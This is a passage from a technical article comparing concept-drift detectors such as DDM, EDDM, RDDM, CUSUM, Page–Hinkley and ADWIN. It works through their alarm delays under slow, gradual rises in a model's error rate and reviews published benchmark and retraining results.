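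Gama and colleagues also ran DDM on 45,312 records of electricity prices from New South Wales. To predict the last day, DDM kept only the latest 3,836 examples for training, and the tree's error was 0.104, compared with 0.187 for a tree trained on everything. DDM evidently chose a good stretch of training data, but nobody knows when drift occurred in these records, so the test can't show how late the alarms came. DDM raised no alarms in a further test on census data from a single point in time. Gama and colleagues take this as evidence that DDM is robust to false alarms, but an insensitive detector would also have raised none.

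### What EDDM and RDDM changed

Baena-García and colleagues proposed EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, in 2006 because DDM has difficulty with very slow change. EDDM measures the number of predictions between one error and the next, which shrinks when errors become more frequent. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of this number and stores the highest value of the mean plus two standard deviations. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, the detector issues a warning when the current value falls below 95 percent of that maximum, and an alarm when it falls below 90 percent.

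EDDM's 90 percent level stays the same as data accumulate. For the coin, the distances average 5 predictions with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the monitored value is 13.9. It falls by a tenth only if the error rate averaged over the whole history rises from 0.20 to at least 0.22. DDM needs a rise of only 0.8/√N after N predictions, which is less than 0.02 once N exceeds 1,600. On the idealised path, EDDM is more sensitive than DDM only after a short history. After 100,000 stable predictions, DDM needs a rise of 0.0025 in the running error rate, and EDDM needs about eight times as much.

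Reviews nevertheless rate EDDM as better than DDM at gradual drift. Bayram and colleagues call it more efficient on such drift, while Khan and Sadaoui limit the advantage to changes at a moderate pace, which fits the calculation better. Khan and Sadaoui also warn that EDDM is sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms. One cause is that an average of only a few dozen distances between errors can set the record, and such an average can easily be 10 percent too high by chance. An unchanged error rate then looks like a deterioration once the average settles. Pesaranghader and colleagues likewise observe frequent alarms early in learning, which they attribute to the small distances between errors at that stage.

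RDDM, the Reactive Drift Detection Method of 2017, keeps DDM's rule but periodically removes old data from long concepts. Bayram and colleagues explain that it does this because DDM loses sensitivity on them. By default in CapyMOA, RDDM cuts a concept back to 7,000 predictions once it reaches 40,000, limits a warning to 1,400 predictions, and sets the warning and alarm levels at 1.773 and 2.258 standard deviations instead of DDM's 2 and 3.

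With a history of 7,000 to 40,000 predictions, RDDM raises an alarm after the coin has drifted at r = 0.0001 for about 1,000 to 1,450 steps. DDM needs 4,000 steps after a million stable predictions. RDDM is faster partly because its alarm level is lower, which also makes false alarms more frequent. According to Bayram and colleagues, RDDM's inventors claim that it detects drift earlier than DDM in most situations, with equal or higher accuracy.

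However, discarding old data makes DDM's record a moving reference. If the coin drifts more slowly than about 0.0000003 per step, its average path doesn't reach the warning level within 40,000 predictions. RDDM then drops the oldest data and calculates a new minimum from predictions that already contain drift. At 0.00000003 per step, this cycle would repeat indefinitely, and alarms would be only slightly more frequent than without drift. DDM, which keeps all its data, would reach its alarm after about 350,000 steps, when the error rate is 0.21. RDDM therefore reacts faster to moderate drift after a long stable period but misses extremely slow drift.

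### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley with a fixed reference

Cumulative detectors avoid DDM's dilution if they measure errors against a fixed rate. Written as a formula, CUSUM's running total changes with each result x_t (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) like this:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

It raises an alarm when g_t exceeds λ. The Page–Hinkley test lets its total m_t fall below zero and stores the lowest value so far, M_t:

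m_t = m_{t−1} + x_t − x̄_t − k

Page–Hinkley raises an alarm when m_t − M_t, the height of the running total above its lowest point so far, exceeds λ. The reference x̄_t is the mean of the results up to step t. A CUSUM test with the same reference gives identical alarms, because stopping the total at zero has the same effect as measuring it from its lowest point.

Pesaranghader and colleagues note that a lower tolerance k speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. CapyMOA's *PageHinkley* and the R function *hcp_page_hinkley* from harbinger both default to k = 0.005 and λ = 50. With these settings, an alarm requires 50 excess errors beyond those the tolerance absorbs.

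Suppose the reference is fixed at the true starting rate. As described earlier, a steady climb of r per step passes the tolerance only after k/r steps. On the average path, the total then grows by a little more at each step and reaches λ after another √(2λ/r) steps. The delay is therefore

t = k/r + √(2λ/r)

For r = 0.000001, the first part takes 5,000 steps and the second takes 10,000, so the alarm comes at step 15,000, after about 113 excess errors. For r = 0.00000001, the tolerance delays the alarm by 500,000 steps. The alarm comes at step 600,000, after 1,800 excess errors, when the error rate has risen only from 0.200 to 0.206.

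At the faster of these two rates, the default settings work about as well as the evidence sum in the previous section. At the slower rate, most of the delay comes from the tolerance, because the error takes k/r steps to cross it, while the second part of the delay grows only with the square root of 1/r. The documentation for cefet-rj-dal's CUSUM detector in R defines the tolerance as the increase in the error rate "that is still considered acceptable". At the default setting, an organisation that makes a million predictions a day would accept up to 5,000 extra errors a day.

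Noise complicates the slow case further, because it also pushes the total up. For a random walk that tends downward by k per step and has variance σ² per step, the mean time until it reaches λ by chance is approximately

(σ² / 2k²) · (e^a − a − 1), with a = 2kλ/σ²

For the unchanged coin with the default settings, this gives about 60,000 steps. A detector that needs 600,000 steps to react to the slow climb would typically raise about ten chance alarms first. The error rate changes by only 0.0006 from one alarm to the next. If operators estimate a new reference after every alarm, the deviation never reaches the tolerance, and alarms are hardly more frequent than without drift.

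An example in the CapyMOA documentation shows the effect of noise. The stream is zeros and ones until step 999, when it jumps to random integers between 4 and 7. Page–Hinkley raises an alarm at step 1,014 and another at step 1,685, although the data source doesn't change after the jump. The integers vary much more than the zeros and ones, and the formula gives them a mean time to a chance alarm of only about 2,300 steps.

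A higher threshold makes chance alarms rarer but modestly lengthens the delay. With λ = 100, the coin's mean time to a chance alarm rises to about 1.6 million steps. The delay grows from 15,000 to 19,100 steps at r = 0.000001, and from 600,000 to 641,000 at r = 0.00000001. The tolerance k still accounts for most of the delay at the slower rate. Shortening that delay would require a lower k, which makes chance alarms more frequent again unless λ rises further.

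### References that rise with the errors

Software libraries rarely use a fixed reference by default. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* compares values with their mean up to the current moment, and the CUSUM detector by cefet-rj-dal subtracts the running error rate. This has a practical advantage, because the user doesn't have to know the model's normal error rate. But if the climb begins with the first prediction, the deviation from such a mean is only rt/2, as with ECDD, and the delay becomes

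t = 2k/r + 2√(λ/r)

CapyMOA's version also multiplies the previous total by a forgetting factor, set to 0.9999, at every step before adding the new deviation. If the deviation stays constant, the total can't grow beyond 10,000 times the part of the deviation that exceeds the tolerance. To reach the threshold of 50, the error rate must be at least 0.01 above the running mean, which is twice the tolerance. If the error rate climbs steadily from the start, it must rise by about 0.02 to get that far above the mean.

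The next table compares the designs for the coin when the climb begins at the first prediction. All cumulative detectors use k = 0.005 and λ = 50. Each cell gives the number of steps to the alarm on the average path, with the excess errors in brackets.

| Drift rate per step | DDM | CUSUM, fixed reference | CUSUM, running mean | Page–Hinkley, running mean and forgetting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
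| 0.0001 | 1,560 (122) | 1,050 (55) | 1,510 (115) | 1,550 (120) |
| 0.000001 | 33,600 (566) | 15,000 (113) | 24,100 (291) | 28,400 (404) |
| 0.00000001 | 725,000 (2,630) | 600,000 (1,800) | 1,140,000 (6,510) | 2,010,000 (20,200) |

At the fastest rate, the three detectors without a fixed reference perform almost equally. At the slowest rate, the forgetting factor triples the excess errors compared with a CUSUM that has the same reference, and DDM does better than both because it has no tolerance. Chance alarms would interrupt most runs of that length, so the last row shows how little the drift contributes to an alarm. All these figures assume a frozen model, since a model that keeps learning changes the error rate that the detector monitors.

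A running mean gives every past result equal weight, so it falls further and further behind a steady climb. The deviation eventually exceeds any tolerance. A reference that forgets old results behaves differently. Suppose that at each step it moves towards the newest result by 1/T of the difference between them, where the time constant T is roughly the number of recent results that matter. If the error rate rises by r per step, the gap between it and the reference widens until the reference also moves by r per step. This happens when gap/T = r, so the gap settles at

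gap = rT

As with the reference that trailed by 1,000 steps, no evidence accumulates while this gap is smaller than k. With T = 1,000 and k = 0.005, this holds for any drift slower than 0.000005 per step. Just below that rate, the error rate rises from 0.20 to nearly 0.70 in 100,000 steps. The model makes about 25,000 excess errors in that time, and the average path never comes close to an alarm.

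It therefore matters whether a forgetting factor applies to the total or to the reference, and libraries' documentation is inconsistent about this. CapyMOA and harbinger apply it to the cumulative total, while scikit-multiflow describes it as weighting the observed value and the mean. A factor of 0.9999 corresponds to T = 10,000. If it applies to the total, the gap must exceed 0.01, which eventually happens when the reference is a running mean. If it applies to the reference, the detector would never detect any drift slower than 0.0000005 per step.

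The forgetting reference hides the drift only in combination with the tolerance. Without a tolerance, the sum of all deviations from the reference equals T times the distance the reference has moved, because each deviation moves it by 1/T of that deviation. With T = 1,000 and λ = 50, the alarm would come once the reference stood 0.05 above its lowest point, which would take about 11,000 steps at a drift of 0.000005 per step. The tolerance removes this signal by subtracting 0.005 at each step, or 500 errors over 100,000 steps. Setting the tolerance k to zero risks false alarms, though, because the reference's lowest point keeps falling by chance over a long run, and ordinary fluctuations can then carry the reference 0.05 above it.

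## What does ADWIN miss, and why do fixed windows miss more?

Detectors that compare two neighbouring windows of fixed length never catch a rise in the error rate that is slower than a certain limit, however large the total rise becomes. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this limit because its window grows for as long as it detects no change. After a long stable period, it catches a slow rise almost as early as a detector that is given the old error rate. But ADWIN discards its oldest data at every alarm, so it soon can no longer compare the model with its original state.

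### Two windows of fixed length

Under a steady climb of at most r per prediction, the averages of two adjacent windows of w predictions differ by at most rw.

If the coin starts with a 0.20 chance of error and drifts at r = 0.00002, its error rate doubles within 10,000 steps. With windows of 500, the drift never separates the two averages by more than about 0.01, while chance alone typically moves their difference by 0.025. At a false-alarm level of δ = 0.002, the formula that ADWIN uses in practice requires a difference of about 0.11 for a single comparison like this one, and an ordinary test of two proportions requires about 0.08, both far more than the drift produces.

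With ADWIN's formula, windows of 500 detect only climbs faster than about 0.0002 per step. Longer windows detect slower drift because the gap between their averages grows with window length while the noise shrinks. Each window needs about 2,400 predictions to detect a climb of r = 0.00002 per step, and about 17,000 to detect r = 0.000001. The required length is proportional to r^(−2/3), the same power as in the delay law for accumulated evidence.

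But long windows react late to faster drift. Two windows of 17,000 need about 2,400 steps to detect a climb of 0.0001 per step, because most of the newer window still holds results from before the climb. Windows of 2,400 would detect it in about 1,500 steps. The user therefore has to guess the speed of the drift in advance.

Some detectors fix only the length of the recent window. *OPTWIN* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023) describes one called STEPD, which compares the latest 30 results with all the earlier ones. After a long stable period the older average hardly moves, so the gap grows with the drift. But with only 30 recent results, the recent error rate must exceed the old one by about 0.22 to be three standard deviations above it. At r = 0.000001, the drift needs at least 220,000 steps to produce that gap, whereas chance produces such a cluster of errors every few thousand steps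 even without drift. Each chance alarm resets STEPD, and its next reference consists of drifted data.

### How ADWIN sets its window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users don't have to guess a time scale for change. ADWIN keeps one window of recent results and does the following at every step:

1. It adds the newest result to the window.
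2. It considers every way to cut the window into an older and a newer part.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut for any cut, it raises an alarm and drops data from the old end until no cut shows such a difference.

For a cut into n0 older and n1 newer results, n in total, the formula is

ε_cut = √(ln(4/δ′) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1 and δ′ = δ/n

Dividing δ by n corrects for the number of possible cuts, since each one is another chance of a false alarm. Because m is never larger than the size of the smaller part, a cut near either end of the window needs a larger difference between the two means to trigger an alarm.

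The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent results between 0 and 1 and therefore has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a less cautious version for practical use. It measures the variance σ² inside the window and treats the averages as roughly normal:

ε_cut = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), with L = ln(2/δ′)

ADWIN has two proven guarantees when it uses the first formula. If the true error rate is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ. If, for some cut, the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN drops the whole older part with probability at least 1 − δ. According to *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021), many rival detectors, including DDM, EDDM and ECDD, have no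 such guarantees.

The first guarantee covers only a single step, so with δ = 0.002 it would permit a false alarm every 500 steps on average. Real false alarms are much rarer, because the formula overstates chance variation and consecutive tests use nearly the same data, but the theorem doesn't give their rate.

Komiyama and colleagues also find a gap in the proof, which treats the window length as fixed although ADWIN chooses it from the data. They repair the proof by requiring the averages of all possible windows in a stream of T steps to be close to their true values simultaneously. With δ = 1/T³, ADWIN then has a probability of at least 1 − 2/T of raising no false alarm over an entire unchanged stream. However, detection is slower. For the coin at r = 0.0001 and T = 100,000, their formula gives an alarm after about 1,900 steps, compared with about 1,100 for the practical version. The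 user also has to know T in advance.

Testing every cut would be slow in a window of a million results, so Bifet and Gavaldà built ADWIN2, which stores the window as a list of buckets and keeps only summary figures for each, such as the sum of its results. The newest buckets hold one result each. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large. With at most five buckets per size, about 90 buckets cover a million results. ADWIN2 tests only the cuts between buckets, which lie close together in recent data and far apart in old data.

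The work per new result thus grows only with the logarithm of the window length, but that can still be too much for very fast streams. In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues identify bottlenecks in ADWIN's throughput and propose ways to run it in parallel.

Fewer cuts also mean fewer chances for a false alarm, so common implementations divide δ by ln n instead of n. For a window of 100,000 results and δ = 0.002, this lowers L from 18.4 to about 9.4, and the alarm for a slow drift comes about a fifth sooner. The correction is lenient, because it accounts for about 12 tests when such a window has about 75 cuts.

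### The delay when the error rate climbs slowly

Suppose the error rate has been stable for so long that the older part of the window gives it almost exactly. After t steps of a steady climb, the results since the climb began average rt/2 above the old level. If ADWIN2 cuts the window where the climb began, the newer part holds t results and m is practically equal to t. The main term of the threshold is then √(2σ²L/t). Setting it equal to rt/2 gives the delay:

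t = 2·(σ²L / r²)^(1/3)

With σ² = 0.16 for the coin and L = 9.4, the alarm comes after about 1,100 steps at r = 0.0001 and about 23,000 steps at r = 0.000001. Two refinements to this estimate roughly cancel out. Leaving the first third of the climb in the older part of the window shortens the delay by about 5 percent, while the second term of the threshold lengthens it by 2 to 9 percent.

A detector given both the old error rate and the slope would need about 970 and 20,800 steps at the same L, so ADWIN2 comes within about 10 percent of it without being given either. The proven guarantee is weaker than this typical behaviour because it requires a gap of 2ε_cut, which a steady climb reaches only after about 1.6 times as many steps.

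The next table compares detectors on the coin after 100,000 stable predictions. Each cell gives the number of steps to the alarm on the average path, with excess errors in brackets. The fixed windows use the practical formula for a single comparison at δ = 0.002.

| Drift rate per step | Fixed windows of 500 | Fixed windows of 5,000 | ADWIN2 | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | no alarm | 1,800 (160) | 1,100 (60) | 2,250 (253) |
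| 0.00001 | no alarm | 5,700 (160) | 4,900 (120) | 7,400 (274) |
| 0.000001 | no alarm | no alarm | 23,000 (265) | 26,000 (338) |

The windows of 5,000 nearly match ADWIN2 at the middle rate, which happens to suit their length. ADWIN2 does well at all three rates because it can cut its window anywhere.

ADWIN2 also avoids the dilution that slows DDM after a long stable past. Its advantage grows with the length of that past and shrinks at the slowest drift rate, where the delay is no longer short compared with the stable past. After a million stable predictions, ADWIN2 still needs about 1,100 steps to detect the drift at r = 0.0001, while DDM's delay rises to 4,000 steps.

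### Bifet and Gavaldà's test with four slopes

Bifet and Gavaldà tested this difference on streams of ones and zeros. The chance of a one stayed at 0.2 until the last 1,000 steps, then rose steadily at one of four slopes between 0.0001 and 0.0004 per step. They compared ADWIN2 with a detector that uses DDM's rule, adjusting ADWIN2's δ so that both had the same false alarm rate. The next table shows the share of rises each detector caught in streams of 100,000 steps. The expected delays come from the formulas above, with δ = 0.002 for ADWIN2, which may differ from the value used in the experiment.

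| Slope per step | ADWIN2 caught | DDM's rule caught | Expected delay, ADWIN2 | Expected delay, DDM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28% | 4% | 1,100 | 2,250 |
| 0.0002 | 89% | 7% | 700 | 1,600 |
| 0.0003 | 84% | 11% | 540 | 1,300 |
| 0.0004 | 89% | 8% | 450 | 1,100 |

The expected delays explain most of the pattern. DDM's rule needs more than 1,000 steps at every slope, so the stream typically ends before DDM raises an alarm, and DDM detects a rise only when chance variation triggers the alarm early. ADWIN2's expected alarm comes just after the stream ends at the gentlest slope and several hundred steps before the end at the others.

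The formula doesn't explain why ADWIN2 still missed 11 to 16 percent of the steeper rises, or why the share it detected stopped increasing with the slope. One possible cause is a false alarm shortly before the rise, which would have left ADWIN2 with too little old data for comparison. A miss in this test means only that ADWIN2 hadn't raised an alarm by the end of the data. If the stream and the rise had continued for a few hundred more steps, ADWIN2 would probably have caught most of the 72 percent it missed at the gentlest slope.

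In streams of only 2,000 steps, the detector with DDM's rule did better than ADWIN2. The error rate was stable for only the first 1,000 steps, too few to dilute the later rise much. DDM's average path reaches the alarm threshold after about 1,100, 680, 530 and 440 steps at the four slopes, so at three of them it does so before the stream ends. ADWIN2 has to compare the rise with a noisy average of 1,000 old results, and its threshold allows for many possible cuts. At a slope of 0.0002 and δ = 0.002, it needs about 850 steps. A looser δ would narrow the gap but cause more false alarms.

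The same holds if the climb begins with the first prediction, because ADWIN2's window then contains only drifting data and no stable past. For the coin, ADWIN2 needs about 2,000 steps at r = 0.0001 and 38,000 at r = 0.000001, compared with 1,560 and 33,600 for DDM. Some of DDM's lead comes from its looser alarm level. ADWIN is therefore poorly suited to a model whose environment begins to change on launch day. A detector that uses an error rate measured before launch, such as CUSUM with a fixed reference, has a clear advantage in that case.

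### What ADWIN forgets after an alarm

Until the first alarm, the stable past in ADWIN's window works much like an anchored reference. Even if the error rate stops climbing early, for instance after rising from 0.20 to 0.22, the evidence of a change keeps growing until ADWIN raises an alarm.

When ADWIN raises an alarm, it discards past data. The version that Komiyama and colleagues analyse drops everything before the cut at once, and scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN* describes the same behaviour. Bifet and Gavaldà's version stops dropping data as soon as no cut stands out, so some stable results can survive the first alarm. If the climb continues, further alarms soon remove those too.

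From then on the window holds only results from the climb. For any cut, the averages of the two parts differ by rn/2, where n is the length of the window. The threshold is lowest for a cut in the middle, where 1/m = 4/n. Ignoring the small second term again, the window can grow to

n = (32σ²L / r²)^(1/3)

before the next alarm. This is the case of a climb without a stable past, so for the coin at r = 0.0001 the limit is again about 2,000 results. ADWIN then drops about half of them and needs another 1,000 steps or so to fill the window again.

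Unlike two fixed windows of 500, ADWIN thus keeps raising alarms for as long as the drift lasts. But each alarm compares averages that differ by about 0.10, whether the error rate has risen by 0.1 or by 0.5 in total. At step 4,000 the coin's error rate is 0.60, and the oldest results in the window date from when it was already about 0.40. The window no longer includes any results from when the error rate was 0.20.

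A climb that stops after the first alarm is a greater problem. Suppose the coin's error rate levels off at 0.31, where ADWIN2 raised its alarm, and ADWIN2 has kept only the last 730 results, which average about 0.04 below the new level. With so few old results, the threshold is about 0.08, so another alarm is unlikely however long the stream continues. If an operator dismisses the single alarm, or a retrained model is no better than the old one, 0.31 becomes ADWIN2's baseline.

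Chance alarms can also remove the stable past from ADWIN2's window before any drift is visible. Suppose they come every 100,000 steps on average, and the error rate rises by 0.00000005 per step. After a chance alarm, ADWIN2 needs a window of about 270,000 results to detect the rise, and it rarely reaches that length before the next chance alarm. The error rate would double from 0.2 to 0.4 over four million steps, with alarms only slightly more frequent than without drift. A stricter δ makes chance alarms rarer and adds little delay, because the delay grows no faster than the cube root of log(1/δ).

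### How much drift can stay inside the window?

The calculations so far assume a climb in a straight line, and so does the informal argument about gradual change in Bifet and Gavaldà's paper. Komiyama and colleagues analyse any drift in which the average moves by at most b per step, in either direction. They first show that ADWIN's window is likely to grow to a length of about b^(−2/3) before drift makes it shrink. They then show that the true averages at any two moments inside the window differ by at most

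3bN + (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

for any N up to the length of the window. If N is about b^(−2/3), both terms are of the order b^(1/3), leaving out logarithmic factors. The window's average therefore stays within about that distance of the current error rate, no matter how long the window becomes. If a larger difference built up inside the window, ADWIN would have cut it.

The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales, but its numerical limit is too loose to be useful. With b = 0.000001 and a stream of a million steps, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 0.9, which barely restricts an error rate between 0 and 1. The average path for a steady climb at that rate is much more favourable, since a window of 38,000 results spans a rise of only about 0.04.

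The theorem also concerns the distance between the window's average and the present error rate. It doesn't limit how far the error rate can drift from its value at the model's launch. Only the first distance matters for an algorithm that uses the window to estimate current conditions.

Komiyama and colleagues use it this way in ADR-bandit, which runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, applies ADWIN's test to each option, and restarts with an empty memory as soon as one test finds a change. In their simulations, a variant that instead keeps the newer part of the window performed almost the same. Under gradual drift, ADR-bandit's regret grows in proportion to b^(1/3)·T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the limit of Besbes and colleagues, whose variation budget is at most bT here, and ADR-bandit reaches it without knowing the budget.

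The result assumes that all options change together, as when a whole machine wears out. Zhang's proof that not knowing the budget hurts the learner's performance relied on options that improve while the learner isn't trying them. If every option changes at once, the learner can detect the change from the options it already uses.

### Limits on the length of the window

Some adaptive detectors limit the length of the window. OPTWIN, proposed by Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, lets its window grow until it detects a drift or the window reaches a size the user chose. At that size, each new result replaces the oldest one.

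Capping ADWIN's window length makes it miss slow drift, as fixed windows do. Once a steady climb of r per step fills a window of maximum length W, the averages of its older and newer parts differ by rW/2 for any cut, and this gap doesn't grow. If ADWIN2 had a cap of 10,000 results, the coin's drift would stay below the threshold at any rate slower than about 0.000007 per step. Just below that limit, the error rate would rise from 0.20 to nearly 0.70 in 70,000 steps without an alarm on the average path. Doubling the cap lowers the limit by a factor of about 2.8. ADWIN2 doesn't need a cap to save memory, since doubling the window adds only about five buckets.

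OPTWIN can detect a change in the spread of errors around the same average, which ADWIN misses because it compares only averages. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald give the example of a model that predicts numbers and whose errors first lie between 0.3 and 0.7, then jump between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5 in both cases. OPTWIN also tests whether the spread has changed, so it would in principle detect a slow increase if enough of that increase built up inside the capped window. This test adds little when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, because the error rate then determines the spread.

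## How often do detectors miss gradual drift in tests?

In published tests, ADWIN misses 20 to 90 percent of gradual drifts, and DDM misses 11 to 80 percent. Much of this variation comes from differences in the model that the detector monitors, the deadline for an alarm and how experimenters score false alarms.

### Two benchmarks with known drift times

Counting missed drifts requires knowing when drift happened. Experimenters know this for synthetic streams because the program that generates the data also switches the concept. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on one synthetic stream with gradual drifts. They repeated the test with three models that learn as data arrive: naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree for streams), and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces branches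 that have become inaccurate.

| Model | Detector | Drifts missed | Mean delay in steps | Mean steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 60% | 2,858 | 91,195 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 20% | 603 | 6,846 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 40% | 975 | 70,801 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 40% | 711 | 1,408 |
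| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 30% | 405 | 4,365 |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 30% | 841 | 28,891 |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 80% | 358 | 23,130 |

ADWIN missed the fewest drifts with two of the models and tied with CUSUM on the third, but it raised more false alarms than CUSUM with all three. Changing only the model raised DDM's miss rate from 40 to 80 percent. The model can have an even larger effect. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) reports that a Page–Hinkley test monitoring an adaptive forest missed all of the largest abrupt drifts.

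The delays in the table are misleading if read alone, because they are averaged only over the drifts each detector caught. DDM has the shortest delay with the adaptive tree, but it caught only one drift in five. A common summary score divides the time between false alarms by the delay and multiplies the result by the share of drifts caught. DDM has the best score with naive Bayes because it almost never raised a false alarm, even though it missed 70 percent of the drifts.

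Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 streams with a score that also counts correct alarms and speed. Streams with gradual drift were mostly harder than those with abrupt drift. ADWIN ranked first for catching drifts, while DDM and Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. All detectors ran with default settings, which probably made some perform worse.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) created drift at known times in real data. They shuffled the records in seven datasets to destroy any existing drift, then swapped labels, reordered features, made a class rarer or made a feature's high values disappear. In the gradual version, the share of altered records rose linearly from zero to one over 500 to 2,500 steps, depending on the dataset. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and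 type of change, and the monitored Hoeffding tree kept learning throughout.

The next table gives the range of average results across the four types of change. Precision is the share of alarms raised during the period when an alarm counted as correct. SEED and STEPD, the two detectors with the best overall results, both compare recent errors with older ones.

| Detector | Abrupt drifts caught | Gradual drifts caught | Precision, gradual drift |
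|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 40–55% | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| CUSUM | 2–26% | 2–17% | 2–13% |
| Page–Hinkley | 0–7% | 1–9% | 1–12% |
| DDM | 4–29% | 69–89% | 4–8% |
| RDDM | 11–33% | 99–100% | 7–8% |
| SEED | 29–93% | 19–87% | 9–33% |
| STEPD | 36–92% | 19–84% | 11–33% |

DDM and RDDM are worse at detecting gradual drift than they appear, because their precision is low. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the transition and a cutoff 500 to 2,500 steps after its end. That period covers about 11 percent of a stream, averaged over the seven datasets, so alarms at random moments would have a precision of about 11 percent. RDDM's precision was 7 or 8 percent. It caught nearly every drift because it raised alarms so often.

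The tuning may have encouraged this. Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of drifts caught. A detector that can't find the drift scores zero if it raises no alarms and slightly above zero if it raises them constantly.

ADWIN's result is easier to interpret because it caught fewer gradual drifts than abrupt ones, even though alarms for gradual drift had twice as long to count as correct. On three synthetic generators, however, its F1 score was higher for gradual drift than for abrupt drift (0.54 against 0.26, 0.54 against 0.04 and 0.08 against 0.04). Gradual drift is therefore not always harder to detect, even within one benchmark.

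### The length of the transition

The tests described so far give little evidence of how the speed of drift affects how often detectors miss it. Cerqueira and colleagues used one transition length per dataset, and Khan and Sadaoui used 1,000 steps throughout their evaluation of 15 methods. In *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a change "incremental" when it takes 50 to 100 steps, and they count an alarm only if it comes within 100 steps of the start. A change that fast is closer to abrupt drift than to the slow drift in the earlier calculations.

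The delay formula from the previous section gives an idea of what a sweep over transition lengths would find. Suppose the coin's error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 after a long stable period, and the model stays frozen. Only the speed of this rise differs between rows of the next table. The last two columns apply two scoring rules, one with a deadline 2,500 steps after the drift starts and the other with a deadline 2,500 steps after it ends.

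| Length of transition | Expected ADWIN2 alarm | Excess errors by then | Deadline counted from the start | Deadline counted from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | step 700 | 50 | caught | caught |
| 10,000 steps | step 3,100 | 100 | missed | caught |
| 100,000 steps | step 14,400 | 210 | missed | caught |

In the earlier calculations, drift that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to trigger an alarm, so the alarm comes after a smaller fraction of the transition. Slower drift therefore looks easier to detect if the deadline for detection is counted from the end of the transition, but harder if it is counted from the start. With a deadline counted from the start, the detector misses nearly all drifts beyond a certain length.

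Benchmarks use both rules. Iovine and colleagues allow a fixed number of steps from the start of the drift, and count a later alarm as both a miss and a false alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues count from the end of the drift, which may partly explain why ADWIN scored better on their gradual synthetic streams. Both rules are valid, but a miss rate means little unless the reader knows the deadline. In Bifet and Gavaldà's slope experiment, a miss meant only that the data had ended before an alarm.

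*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) comes closest to a sweep over drift speed, though it is from a different field. It studies agents that control simulated robots and use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next. Detectors monitor the model's prediction errors for signs of gradual drift. In all four environments, and for all three families of detector, the detection rate jumped from about 0 to about 100 percent as the drift grew more intense. The drift intensity at which the jump occurred depended on the detector's sensitivity and the noise in the environment, but the jump kept the same steep shape.

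The finite length of a test can produce such a jump by itself. For the coin, a detector that knows the old error rate gathers enough evidence within 10,000 steps only if the drift is faster than about 0.0000026 per step. With 100,000 steps, the limit is 32 times lower, at about 0.00000008. A drift that seems undetectable in a short experiment may therefore be detectable in a longer one. The sweep also varied the intensity of the drift, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the same total change over more steps.

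### Retraining triggered by ADWIN

Organisations can let a detector decide when to retrain a model, but retraining on a fixed schedule is more common. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared such policies in 3,933 runs on three datasets: a synthetic stream, network traffic records (LUFlow) and loan applications (LendingClub). One policy retrained the model on a fixed schedule, another whenever the recent error rate passed a fixed limit, and a third whenever ADWIN raised an alarm. A baseline never retrained. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and in the main runs a new model took between 11 and 520 steps to go into service.

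The synthetic stream had 10,000 examples, and the drift began halfway through. In the gradual version, the rule that assigns labels moved from the old concept to the new one over 1,000 steps. The next table gives the average accuracy after the drift began for a model that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 |
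| Fixed error limit | 0.618 | 0.614 |
| ADWIN alarm | 0.614 | 0.552 |
| No retraining | 0.489 | 0.501 |

Under gradual drift, ADWIN recovered 5 points of accuracy, while the schedule recovered 21. ADWIN used only 30 percent of its retraining budget, and Dasari concludes that it cannot detect gradual drift because the error rate never jumps sharply enough.

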